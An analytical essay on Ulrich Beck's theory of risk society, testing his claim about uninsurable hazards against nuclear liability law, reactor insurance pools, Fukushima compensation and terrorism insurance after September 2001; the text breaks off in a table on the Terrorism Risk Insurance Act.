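# Ulrich Beck's Risk Society: Technological Hazards That Insurance and Responsibility Cannot Contain

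## What Beck meant by a risk society

In 1986 the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "risk society" to mean a society that spends more and more of its effort debating, preventing and managing dangers it has itself produced. His examples were radioactive fallout, pesticide residues and dying forests, and later climate change, terrorism and financial crises. He claimed that such dangers follow from the success of industry and science, and that the institutions industrial countries had built to protect against harm (insurance, expert assessment, liability law, the nation-state itself) cannot cope with them. According to *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011), a collection for the book's twenty-fifth anniversary, the phrase became one of the most cited concepts in public debate, partly because of the food scares of the 1990s, the war on terror and the reactor accident at Fukushima.

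### The book and the reactor

Beck (1944–2015) grew up in Hanover, began a law degree in Freiburg and after one term moved to Munich to study sociology, philosophy, psychology and political science. His early research was on work and occupations. According to LMU Munich's *Personal Data* page, he held chairs at Münster, at Bamberg from 1981 and at Munich from 1992, and a visiting post at the London School of Economics. In 2011 he sat on the commission that advised the German government on nuclear energy and its alternatives. He died of a heart attack on 1 January 2015, according to the University of Bamberg's *In Remembrance of Ulrich Beck*.

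His main books on the subject are *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), *Gegengifte* ("antidotes", 1988), *World Risk Society* (1999) and *Weltrisikogesellschaft* (2007, in English as *World at Risk*). *The Metamorphosis of the World* came out in 2016, after his death.

Beck finished the manuscript of *Risikogesellschaft* only a few weeks before the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, according to a 2020 paper from HSPV NRW, a German college for police and public administration. He then added a second preface. Its opening lines, which the publisher reprints on the book's Frankfurt Rights page, put Chernobyl at the end of a list that includes two world wars, Auschwitz, Nagasaki, Harrisburg and Bhopal. Beck wrote that all the violence people had inflicted on each other had until then involved a category of "others": Jews, Blacks, women, asylum seekers, dissidents. Fallout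 seemed to him to abolish this category, since no one could get away from it.

The first printing of Beck's *Risk Society* sold out quickly. In their introduction to the English translation (1992), Scott Lash and Brian Wynne put German sales at about 60,000 copies in five years, a figure that hardly any post-war work of social science except textbooks had reached. Chernobyl explains some of this success, but West Germans had been arguing about technological hazards for years. The historian Martin Geyer writes in *Risk and Security since the 1970s* that their dispute over nuclear power was already intense in the early 1970s and later spread to chemical waste, asbestos, acid rain and food. Beck named this dispute and explained it with a theory of history.

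In the preface, Beck says that the book does not follow the lines of empirical social research and that he wrote it "without any methodological safeguards". He compares himself to an observer in the early nineteenth century trying to make out the industrial age behind a crumbling feudal façade. The historian Gabriele Metzler (2010), in *Demokratisierung des Risikos?*, finds the book's three parts only loosely joined and its empirical basis often vague. She also recalls a review by the sociologist Hartmut Esser, who suspected that the chapters on private life described people with the leisure to write about the world's troubles beside a glittering lake, while most others still had ordinary shortages to deal with. Beck had mentioned in his preface that he wrote much of the book on a hill above Lake Starnberg. These criticisms don't refute Beck, but the book illustrates its thesis more than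 it tests it.

### The calculus of risk

Industrial society had a good way of dealing with harm, which Beck called the calculus of risk, and his argument depends on how well it worked. When a machine takes off one worker's hand, it is a misfortune or somebody's fault, but the number of such injuries among ten thousand workers over ten years is fairly steady. If one worker in a thousand is injured this way each year, and each injury costs 20,000 marks in treatment and lost wages, an insurer covering ten thousand workers should expect about ten injuries a year and a bill of about 200,000 marks. A yearly premium of 20 marks per worker, plus something for bad years and office costs, covers this. The expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage, so nobody needs to know in advance who will be injured.

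Merchants used this method for ships and cargoes long before factories existed. States later extended it to accidents at work, invalidity, old age and sickness, by pooling individual misfortunes and working out their frequency. Beck took his account of the political result from François Ewald, a French philosopher and historian of insurance who had been Michel Foucault's assistant. Ewald's central case was a French law of 1898 on accidents at work. Before it, an injured worker generally had to prove in court that the employer was at fault, and many could not. After it, the employer owed a fixed compensation whoever was to blame, because legislators had come to see accidents as a regular, statistically predictable cost of running industry. For Ewald, the welfare state applies this arrangement to society as a whole. With accident tables and a rule that compensates damage with money, a state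 can promise its citizens security against a future that nobody can foresee.

Beck read the promise as a kind of contract. He placed it somewhere between liberalism and socialism, since it admits that the industrial system causes harm but still gives individuals a part in preventing and paying for it. The contract also secured consent, because people put up with dangerous factories partly on the understanding that somebody would pay when things went wrong. For Beck, a risk society is one in which the contract visibly fails for the largest hazards, which calls that consent into question. His first piece of evidence was that nuclear plants are neither privately insured nor insurable, a claim that can be tested against the history of nuclear liability.

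### Danger, risk and catastrophe

Beck never settled on one meaning for the word "risk". In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society*, he defines it as a systematic way of dealing with the hazards that modernization brings about. In the next sentence he uses it for the consequences of modernization themselves, and a page later for radioactivity and the toxins in air, water and food.

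By the time of Beck's *Living in the world risk society* (2006), a public lecture in London, risk had come to mean the anticipation of catastrophe. Once a bomb goes off, it is a catastrophe, and the risk is now of another attack, of inflation, or of harm to civil liberties. In *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, Beck also distinguished risk, which presupposes a decision, from danger, which nature causes without one. Earthquakes are dangers in this sense, while reactors are risks. But in the same passage he also calls the new man-made uncertainties "dangers", and his examples blur the distinction too. In the London lecture, he lists the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 among the forces of nature that escape human control, although the water came through levees that engineers had designed.

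*World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* contains Beck's tidiest scheme, which separates threats, risks and manufactured uncertainties. Threats come from outside, from God or nature. Risks are uncertainties that an actuary can calculate and an insurer can cover. Manufactured uncertainties arise from human decisions, and actuarial calculation does not capture them. The scheme usefully reserves the word "risk" for what the older method of calculation and insurance can handle.

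Metzler complains that the 1986 book never separates *Risiko* from *Gefahr*, the German word for danger, and contrasts it with the work of Niklas Luhmann, Beck's rival in German theory. Luhmann's distinction is clearer. A possible loss is a risk for the person whose decision may cause it and a danger for the person who has to live with that decision, so one power station can be both. Beck comes close to this in Seoul when he speaks of a radical asymmetry between those who take risks and profit from them and those who suffer the side effects without a say.

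Beck's loose use of "risk" matters most where it hides a choice between two meanings. If risk means the anticipation of disaster, then Beck can say, as he did in London, that it makes no difference whether the world has objectively become safer, because the expectation is enough to compel action. He can't say this if risk means the hazard itself, such as a toxin in food. His claims about insurance depend on the second meaning, since they concern what hazards are like, while his claims about politics mostly depend on the first. Geyer reports that the anthropologist Mary Douglas attacked Beck for treating risks as given and real, when she thought the interesting question was why a particular group fears what it fears. Beck later moved a good way towards her view without giving up his earlier claims.

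### What is new about the new risks

Both lectures give the new dangers the same three marks, and each mark takes away something that the calculus needs.

Insurers need to know roughly where losses can fall, but Beck argued that the new dangers are not confined to a place. They cross borders. Norway and Sweden have hardly any polluting industry of their own, yet they lose trees to other countries' emissions. The dangers can also outlast the people who cause them, as nuclear waste does, so nobody can reliably say what the harm will be or who will suffer it. In the first chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck writes that the victims of a reactor accident include people born years later and far away. Finally, the chain of causes grows so long and tangled that nobody can confidently trace an effect to its cause, as in Beck's example of the financial crisis.

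The calculus also requires an estimate of how often the harm will occur. Beck held that the consequences of the new dangers are incalculable in principle, because science itself has opened up gaps in knowledge and people disagree about what anyone should have to accept. The remaining requirement is that money can at least roughly make good the loss. If the climate has changed irreversibly, if genetic intervention has altered human beings for good, or if terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, payment comes too late. Beck again draws on Ewald, who argued that compensation then gives way to precaution, which means trying to prevent harm before anyone has proved that it will happen.

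A hazard can have some of these marks without the others. A financial crash crosses borders and has causes that economists dispute for decades, but its victims lose money, which can in principle be repaid, though "in principle" is a strong phrase for something that comes in degrees. Acid rain also crosses borders, but chemists can trace it. The theory seems most convincing for hazards that have all three marks, and nuclear accidents were Beck's model for these.

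Beck also argued that people can no longer rely on their senses to detect hazards, as they could when hazards were visible or smelled bad. He recalls the filth in the streets of old Paris, and a story that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on its fumes before they could drown. Radioactivity and traces of pesticide have no smell, and people know of them only through measurements and the experts who make them. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, Beck (1987) applied to the senses the German legal term for declaring a person incompetent to manage his own affairs. He noticed the change in newspapers in the year after Chernobyl, when abbreviations like "rem" (a unit of radiation dose) and "GAU" (the worst accident for which a reactor's designers have to plan) appeared on the front page.

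Beck concludes that a hazard of this kind exists at first only as knowledge about it, which experts, journalists and lawyers can magnify or play down. In their introduction to *Risk Society*, Lash and Wynne give the example of British farm workers who complained that herbicides were making them ill. The government's Pesticides Advisory Committee, composed largely of toxicologists, reviewed the scientific literature on the chemicals and found no risk. When objections forced it to look again, it reached the same conclusion, provided that the herbicides were manufactured and used under the correct conditions. The farm workers were the experts on the conditions of use, and they knew that labels got lost, protective clothing was poor and spraying went ahead in the wrong weather. Beck's point about the senses therefore needs a qualification, because workers who cannot smell dioxin may still know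 something decisive that laboratory scientists do not.

### Measurable risk and uncertainty

Beck borrowed an old idea from economics, that some futures cannot be calculated. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that one can measure and "uncertainty" for those that one cannot. One of his examples was the champagne trade. Bottles burst in the cellar, but in a fairly constant proportion, so the maker can treat the breakage as a known cost. The maker cannot calculate a new product's chance of selling in this way, because there is no series of similar cases from which to take a proportion.

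John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 1937. Unlike roulette, he wrote, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time are uncertain in his sense of the word, and so is the obsolescence of a new invention. There is no scientific basis for calculating any probability about them. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Beck quotes the passage in his London lecture but leaves out Keynes's first example, the prospect of a European war. Beck adds that later economists neglected the warning.

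Beck stretches the idea beyond what the quotation supports. Keynes's examples are outcomes that everyone can name but nobody can give odds on. Beck worried at least as much about outcomes that nobody has thought of, and his favourite example was the refrigerant gases called CFCs. Scientists first hypothesised their effect on the ozone layer in 1974, some forty-five years after the gases were discovered, so no one in 1930 could have had even a vague opinion about its probability. Advances in technology can increase this second kind of ignorance, a point Knight and Keynes do not make, because each new substance may have effects that no one yet knows to look for.

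Some statisticians reject the distinction. Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that anyone who makes consistent choices behaves as if he had a probability for every outcome, including copper prices and wars. On this view, the probabilities differ only in how much evidence supports them. This counts against Beck's claim that some hazards are incalculable "in principle". It does less damage to his argument about insurance, because an insurer who has to pay out in full wants a premium based on more than a consistent guess.

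When experience gives no odds, Beck says, people have to add imagination, suspicion, fiction and fear to what they know, and take all sorts of improbable scenarios into account. Ewald compares this precautionary attitude to Descartes' exercise of supposing that a deceiving demon may be at work in the most innocent undertaking. But fear can lead people to act as well as to hold back. Beck's example is the Iraq war of 2003, which was fought at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from reaching terrorists, though nobody could know whether they would. He saw that doing nothing would also have rested on ignorance. He offers no rule for choosing between acting and doing nothing, and it is hard to see how his theory could supply one.

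### Reflexive modernization

Beck made his account of technological hazards part of a broader view of history, which he called reflexive modernization. "Reflexive" has two senses here. The side effects of modernization come back to affect the society that produced them, and that society, including its scientists, begins to examine modernization itself.

In the preface to *Risk Society*, Beck argues roughly that modernization in the nineteenth century replaced feudal society with industrial society, which people then mistook for modernity in its finished form. He thought industrial society had only ever been half modern, because it professed universal principles (equality, civil rights, argument, doubt) but applied them selectively. Scientists questioned the objects they studied much more than the foundations and consequences of science. Parliaments were democratic, but the decisions that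 changed everyday life most, about which technologies to develop, were made by firms and laboratories without a vote. Citizens were formally equal, but the nuclear family assigned roles by sex in a way Beck called feudal. As modernization continues, it reaches these protected areas too. Women enter paid work, the public applies scientific doubt to science, and voters want a say in what a chemical plant makes. The institutions of industrial society become unstable because the principles behind them are being applied more widely.

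Beck therefore insisted that the change comes from industry's success. Industry reduced material need in the rich countries, but it also produced hazards on a new scale, and people who are no longer hungry are less willing to accept poisoned rivers in exchange for food. He expected that, as material need became less pressing, conflicts over the distribution of hazards would overlap with the older conflicts over wealth and cut across class lines. His slogan was that smog is democratic, and data on air pollution can be used to test whether hazards do cut across class lines.

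The preface also makes fun of the prefix "post", which Beck thought had become a substitute for working out what was changing. Postmodern writers held that the age of reason and progress was over. Beck replied that the principles of modernity continue while its institutions break. He called the industrial society of the nation-state *first modernity* and what is now emerging *second modernity*. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens reached similar conclusions largely on his own. Metzler thinks the break is less sharp than Beck made out, since Beck wants to leave industrial society behind yet keeps its faith that modernization goes forward. That seems fair, and Beck would probably have accepted much of it, since he says explicitly that reflexive modernization means more modernity.

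Beck was vague about when the risk society began. In 1986 he put the start of West Germany's transition in the early 1970s at the latest, and wrote that "we do not yet live in a risk society". In 2006 he wrote that modern society had become one. In 2008 he dated the start of the change to the late 1960s. He also warned that countries such as South Korea and China, which had industrialized within a generation under authoritarian states, became risk societies in a different way.

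Beck used four more terms for what he expected to follow. *Organized irresponsibility* is an arrangement in which many institutions have authority over a hazard but none can be held to account for it. *Relations of definition* are the rules, institutions and capacities that determine what counts as a risk, what counts as proof and who receives compensation. Beck gave them the role in risk society that Marx gave relations of production in capitalism. *Sub-politics* covers decisions that shape society but are made outside parliament and government, by firms, laboratories, professions, consumers or protest movements. The *cosmopolitan moment* is his claim that shared global danger pushes strangers and rival states to communicate and cooperate. He thought the only other possible responses to such danger were denial and apathy.

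## Nuclear liability and the limit of private insurance

In writings after his 1986 book, Beck proposed that a society can be recognised as a risk society once private insurers will no longer cover its largest hazards. The historian Christoph Wehner notes that this idea is missing from the 1986 book. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, puts such uninsurable hazards at the centre of the whole theory.

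The test is appealing partly because insurers have no general objection to technology and lose money when they misjudge it. If they refuse to cover a reactor that engineers call safe, the criticism comes from business rather than from environmentalists. In the newspaper article *All aboard the nuclear power superjet*, Beck (2008) compared governments that promote reactors to people urging passengers onto an aircraft for which nobody has built a landing strip.

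Engineers estimate how often a reactor will fail. In 1987 Beck complained that such an estimate offers only probable safety and would remain true even if three or four more reactors blew up. He overstated the point, since four explosions in a few years would be good evidence that the estimate was wrong. Insurers, by contrast, have to decide whether to stake money on the estimate, and they may accept every figure the engineers give and still decline.

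### What an insurer needs

The calculus of risk starts from an estimate of the average loss. Reactor accidents, unlike factory injuries, are so rare that engineers must estimate their probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, and this estimate leaves out any sequence of failures that nobody thought of. The insurer also has to know the most it could owe. A fire insurer's payout on a house cannot be much more than the house is worth, but the damage from a radioactive release depends on the wind, the rain and the number of people who live downwind. The insurer's liability therefore has no obvious ceiling unless a legislature sets one.

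Pooling works only if the losses are mostly independent. Kitchen fires usually happen separately, but a single flood can fill every cellar in a street.

Insurers also need capital from the start, because premiums accumulate slowly and an accident may happen in the first year. The investors who provide this capital expect a return whether or not an accident happens. Insurers must also avoid moral hazard, where having a policy makes its holder careless. Reactor owners have a good reason to be careful because they would lose a very expensive reactor in an accident, but a cap on liability weakens this incentive because other people bear the damage above the cap.

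In the 1950s insurers had almost none of this. According to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, part of a study of nuclear third-party liability insurance in the European Union, the recent memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki influenced how they first saw the hazard. In 1956 British insurers formed a pool in which many companies combined their capacity, and other countries copied it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. Reitsma (2012) told a nuclear law congress in Vienna that before reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) back such a pool, they ask for liability laws in line with the international conventions, and for technically acceptable plants or adequate official supervision. Insurers therefore rely on engineers for technical matters, although Beck expected insurers to contradict them.

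### One reactor and four hundred

Suppose a reactor has one chance in 100,000 of a severe accident in any year, and the accident would do $500 billion of damage. (Both figures are invented.) The expected loss is then $5 million a year. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a premium equal to the expected loss would add about six hundredths of a cent to the cost of each one.

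The insurer also needs $500 billion on hand. If investors want 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, it costs $25 billion a year, which is five thousand times the expected loss and adds about $3 to the price of each kilowatt-hour. Nobody would buy electricity at that price, so the insurer has to refuse cover even if the engineer's estimate of the probability is exactly right.

If 400 reactors share one fund and their accidents are independent, each reactor still pays $5 million for its expected loss. But the chance of two accidents in the same year is only about 1 in 125,000, so the same $500 billion can cover all 400 reactors, and the capital costs each of them $62.5 million. The total premium is $67.5 million per reactor, or a little under a cent per kilowatt-hour, which is expensive but which a utility could afford.

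Suppose next that the engineers have underestimated the probability by a factor of ten. For a reactor insured on its own, the premium barely rises, from $25.005 billion to $25.05 billion. In the pool, the expected loss rises to $50 million per reactor and the premium rises by two thirds.

| | One reactor alone | 400 reactors sharing a fund | 400 reactors, accidents ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
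| Yearly chance that the fund must pay | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 250 | about 1 in 25 |
| Expected loss per reactor | $5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Cost of capital per reactor | $25 billion | $62.5 million | $62.5 million |
| Yearly premium per reactor | $25.005 billion | $67.5 million | $112.5 million |

The error does more harm when the insurer decides how much capital to hold. *NTPL Insurance Capacity Available* explains that in Europe the requirement depends on an insurer's size and risk profile. The rule of thumb is that an insurer should be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. A pool with a 1 in 250 chance of paying out could, if it had no other business, meet that rule with hardly any capital. At 1 in 25, it needs the whole $500 billion. So an insurer that cannot tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000 cannot tell whether the pool needs $500 billion or almost nothing.

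Experience does not settle how likely a major reactor accident is. Roughly 430 reactors were running at any time in the twenty-five years between Chernobyl and Fukushima, which makes about 11,000 reactor-years before the next comparable accident. A wait of this length is more likely if the probability of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year than if it is 1 in 100,000, but less than four times as likely, and the count combines reactors of very different designs.

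The assumption of independence is also doubtful. One tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was shut down, so the companies that would have had to refill a Japanese fund had just lost their nuclear income. Beck wrote in the 2008 article that improbable accidents become more probable as the number of plants grows. The table supports this, though each new plant also adds a contributor to the fund.

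### Caps and pools in law

The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, the year its first large civilian power reactor started up. According to EBSCO, the act originally provided for $60 million of private insurance for each plant and up to $500 million from the government. By Beck's test, the country therefore became a risk society more than ten years before the late 1960s, the earliest date he gave for the change.

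The government has since stepped back, and compensation now comes first from insurance and then from an industry pool. Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If the damage is greater, every owner of a large reactor in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme and a 5 per cent surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting their full contributions would take more than six years. The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide on any further payment, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In March 2024 Congress gave regulators until the end of 2065 to bring new reactors into the scheme. Some lawyers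 now propose the scheme as a model for artificial intelligence.

In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. This resembles the French accident law of 1898, except that the American owner owes a fixed maximum to all the victims together, not a fixed sum to each. People near a plant cannot insure themselves privately either, because every ordinary property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents.

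The insurers' part of the scheme has worked so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters gave advances to evacuated families, who later returned several thousand dollars they had not spent. The pool eventually paid about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and no American accident has cost more than the insurers' share. In 2025, a site with a single reactor paid about $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover. That premium would match the insurers' expected losses if they expected to pay the full sum about once every 450 years. But it also has to cover capital, small claims and offices, so the insurers' estimate of the probability of a full loss cannot be inferred from it.

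Most other nuclear countries belong to one of two treaty systems, the Paris Convention of 1960, which is mainly western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which operates under the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, exempt the companies that built and supplied the plant, require the operator to hold cover, and set a time limit for claims. The Soviet Union had joined neither when fallout from Chernobyl reached western Europe, and it paid no compensation abroad. The sums are modest, with a 1997 revision of the Vienna treaty requiring states to make available at least 300 million special drawing rights, around $400 million.

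The Paris system has been more generous since its revised version took effect in 2022. According to UVEK's *Erläuterungen zur Revision vom November 2026 der KHV* (2026), the Swiss energy department's notes on a draft ordinance, the operator must cover at least €700 million, the operator or the state brings this up to €1.2 billion, and thirteen member states together add €300 million.

According to the European Nuclear Society's *Liability for nuclear facilities*, a German operator is liable without limit, even when it is not at fault, but has to show financial security of only €2.5 billion. Insurers provided only about the first €256 million of that, and the power companies guaranteed the rest for each other. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so in practice bankruptcy limits what an operator pays, even without a legal cap like the American one.

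### Pricing the whole disaster

Three weeks after the tsunami at Fukushima, the consultancy Versicherungsforen Leipzig published an estimate of what full insurance would cost, commissioned by the German Renewable Energy Federation, which represents nuclear power's competitors. *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011) combined published estimates of the probability and damage of a nuclear disaster with its own assumptions. The average sum to be insured came to about €6,090 billion, more than twice Germany's annual economic output at the time.

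They then calculated the premium needed to raise this sum. If the money had to be available after a hundred years, each insured plant would pay €19.5 billion a year, and nuclear electricity would cost between €0.139 and €2.36 more per kilowatt-hour. If it had to be available after ten years, the increase would be between €3.96 and €67.3. German households paid about €0.25 per kilowatt-hour in total at the time.

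Very little of the spread in the price ranges comes from uncertainty about reactors. A fund that takes in €19.5 billion a year and earns 2 per cent interest holds about €6,090 billion after a hundred years. The premium therefore appears to be calculated as savings toward a disaster that is assumed to be certain, so the probability of an accident does not affect it. The top of each price range is seventeen times the bottom, and Germany had seventeen reactors. The lower price seems to assume that they all pay into one fund, and the higher price that each reactor has its own. If 400 reactors shared the fund, the price increase with a hundred-year saving period would be about 0.6 cents. *The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, gives a much lower estimate of several million euros a year per plant for the uninsured risk. Allowing for people's aversion to very large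 losses makes that figure dozens of times higher, so the estimates depend heavily on the method.

Swiss officials have to put a price on nuclear accident risk, because the state covers whatever private insurers exclude and charges the operators for it. Until now they have derived the accident probabilities partly from private insurers' premiums, with odd results. The state's premium for the Mühleberg plant, which has closed, was higher than those for the Gösgen and Leibstadt plants, which are still running. It also rose whether private premiums rose or fell. The obvious remedy was to ask the insurers how they calculate their premiums, but they treat this as a trade secret. This secrecy is a problem for Beck's theory, which relies on insurers' judgments as evidence.

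The draft ordinance replaces the old method with 383 confidential accident scenarios written by experts from the plant operators' association. The Swiss nuclear inspectorate reviewed them but said it could judge the size of the damage only to a very limited extent. The Swiss figures therefore rely on a party with an interest in the result, as do the Leipzig figures, which come from a study that the industry's competitors paid for.

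Actuaries then fit a Pareto distribution to the scenarios. In this distribution, the chance of a loss above a given size falls as a power of that size. If the exponent is 1.5, a loss ten times as large is about thirty times rarer. The premium is the average loss plus a surcharge of a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how far losses scatter around the average. The surcharge is the larger part of the premium.

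The draft allows exponents between 1 and 3. At 2 or below, a Pareto distribution has no finite standard deviation, and at 1 it has no finite average either, because ever larger losses keep adding to the total. The formula still gives a price because the law caps the cover at €1.2 billion. Without that cap, the price for the most extreme hazards would depend on a guess about the worst physically possible accident. The uncapped case is about as close as actuarial practice comes to Beck's idea of a hazard that is incalculable in principle.

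### What Fukushima cost

Japanese law, like German law, put no ceiling on an operator's liability, and it required cover of ¥120 billion for a large plant. Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state covered these under separate contracts, for which the operators paid a fee. TEPCO, the utility that ran Fukushima Daiichi, received ¥188.9 billion under these state contracts. In an August notice, TEPCO (2026) expected its compensation payments to pass about ¥11,741 billion by the end of September 2026, some sixty-two times the indemnity.

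The rest came as grants from a corporation that the Japanese government set up after the accident. TEPCO has applied to it 172 times. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators pay it yearly contributions, so Japan has in effect created an operators' pool after the accident, with the state advancing the money.

TEPCO had settled about 3.6 million compensation cases by April 2025, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Nearly two thirds of the money, ¥7,408.8 billion including decontamination, went to companies and sole traders. People who had left their homes without an evacuation order, or had other losses from voluntary evacuation, made up more than half of the cases and received ¥447.1 billion, about ¥225,000 per case.

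Litigation also continues. On 2 September 2026 an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence but, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, did not hold the government responsible.

The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. It calculates that liability for a similar accident at three reactors on one American site would be limited to $47.8 billion.

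### Subsidy, capital or ignorance

Many critics of nuclear power see the liability caps as an ordinary subsidy. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* says that the industry pays the first $16.1 billion and taxpayers must cover the rest. On this view, insurance stops where it does because the law removes owners' need to buy more, and Beck has mistaken a political favour for a property of reactors. *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, argues that investors need certainty about liability for an "unlikely" accident.

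The charge of subsidy seems right but incomplete. A submission to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2011) after Fukushima all but conceded it. The submission assumed that the state must finally cover risks too large for private firms, and suggested counting them as a cost of public policy instead of a cost of electricity. But the charge is about who pays, and does not explain why utilities and reactor suppliers wanted limits on liability in the 1950s, before there was any cap to discourage them from buying insurance. Beck could accept the word "subsidy" and add that the state was paying because insurers would not cover the risk.

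The capital argument is more damaging to Beck. In the worked example, an insurer refuses to cover a single reactor even though everyone knows the exact probability of an accident, so a refusal cannot by itself show that a hazard is incalculable. The world's reinsurers together have about $700 billion in capital, which they also need for earthquakes and storms, so a $500 billion loss is too big for them.

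Yet this does not explain why private cover is so low. The 2017 hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria cost private insurers roughly $90 billion in total, about the same as the compensation after Fukushima, and the insurers stayed in business. For an American nuclear site they offer $500 million. That is less in real terms than the $60 million they offered in 1957, which would be nearly $700 million today, so almost seventy years of experience have not made them willing to cover more. Insurers have more than a century of hurricane records but only a handful of severe reactor accidents to study, which probably helps explain the low cover. The law also plays a part, since nobody needs insurance against a liability that the law has removed.

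The exclusions below the cap are better evidence, because a shortage of capital cannot explain them. Swiss private insurers cover the full €1.2 billion for an ordinary reactor accident. For the same reactor and the same sum, they exclude war damage, cover only half of the liability for harm that occurs even though radiation stayed within the legal limits, and refuse claims made more than ten or, in some cases, twenty years after the accident. The British government has likewise had to sell operators an indemnity for injury claims made ten to thirty years after an accident. Ministers called this a gap in the insurance market in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

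Beck looks right about late injuries. A cancer that appears twenty-five years after a radioactive release looks like any other cancer, so an insurer would have to set money aside for decades to cover claims that nobody can count or trace. Beck's point that people cannot sense radiation also has a legal consequence. According to the Swiss notes, the state must record where radioactivity fell, or victims will struggle to prove anything later.

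The exclusion of war from private insurance supports Beck less. The actuary Fackler treats the availability of cover as a good indicator of whether a risk is known, and gives war as his example of a loss whose scope and probability nobody can calculate. But insurers generally refused to cover war damage on land before there were any reactors, so their refusal is not evidence of a new kind of society. War would also affect many policyholders at once, which is reason enough for insurers to exclude it.

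The limit of private insurance can also shift, although the phrase "in principle" suggests that it is fixed. Since 2023 Swiss private insurers have raised their cover from one billion francs to €1.2 billion and accepted several risks that they previously excluded in whole or in part. They now cover terrorist attacks on reactors but not war damage, although the odds of a terrorist attack are hardly easier to calculate. Beck's critics cited such cases to argue that insurers do cover incalculable losses, an objection he took up in *World at Risk*.

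## Terrorism cover after 11 September 2001

Beck's critics relied on terrorism more than on any other case, because insurers had to decide within weeks whether to keep covering a hazard for which they had hardly any statistics. Before September 2001, American commercial property policies usually covered terrorism without naming it, and insurers charged nothing for it. The attacks led to claims of around $40 billion, according to *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen 2009), a study of how Congress dealt with terrorism insurance. That was about twice the cost of Hurricane Andrew in 1992, adjusted for inflation.

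Insurers paid the claims, even though ordinary policies exclude war and President Bush had called the attacks a new kind of war. The Globalist's *Insuring against terror* reports that no company dared to refuse a claim and that all of them had enough capital. According to the Cato Institute's *Terrorism insurance 2005*, nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers shared the bill, and European reinsurers paid the largest part. Congress had reduced that bill by limiting the airlines' liability to the insurance they held, eleven days after the attacks. It also set up a fund that paid about $7 billion of public money to the injured and to the families of the dead, who in return gave up their right to sue the airlines.

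Most reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism. They could do so quickly because their contracts usually run for a year, and the few that continued charged very high prices. This left primary insurers holding the risk alone, so they excluded terrorism from new commercial policies and sold cover for it separately, if at all.

After the attacks, some customers could not buy terrorism cover at any price. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) points out that this is odd to economists, who expect insurers to raise the price when they discover that a hazard is worse than they thought. Part of the explanation is that a decade of natural disasters and a falling stock market had already reduced reinsurers' capital. Insurers also had no earlier price for terrorism to raise. Beck describes a calculus of risk that works until a new hazard breaks it, but insurers had never applied that calculus to terrorism,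 which they had covered because they hadn't thought about it.

The director of aviation at New Orleans airport told Congress that, until the end of September 2001, the airport paid $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against nearly everything, including war and terrorism. After 20 September the only offer excluded both. Then one insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and another offered the same for just over $300,000. By 24 October the airport could buy a further $100 million for $573,000. The price per million dollars of cover had fallen from $9,000 to under $6,000 in about a month.

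Bougen takes this as evidence that insurers had quickly learned enough about terrorism to price it. That seems doubtful, since nobody can have learned much in a month about how often terrorists would attack American airports. The sellers probably learned what frightened customers would pay, and they had capped their losses in advance. Still, cover returned without statistics or federal money, which is a problem for Beck's argument.

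### The federal backstop

Insurers asked Congress for help in terms very close to Beck's. In written testimony in October 2001, an industry representative said terrorism was not quantifiable and therefore not insurable, but told the committee in person that it was not quantifiable "at this stage". The Treasury took this milder view and asked for a transition period in which private insurers could learn to price the new risk.

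In November 2002 Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which was to last three years. It requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline, and commits the Treasury to sharing very large losses. Congress has since made the terms harsher for insurers.

| | 2003 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses needed before the Treasury pays (the trigger) | $5 million | $200 million |
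| Insurer's deductible, as a share of its premiums the year before | 7 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Treasury's share of losses above the deductible | 90 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Yearly limit on insured losses under the scheme | $100 billion | $100 billion |

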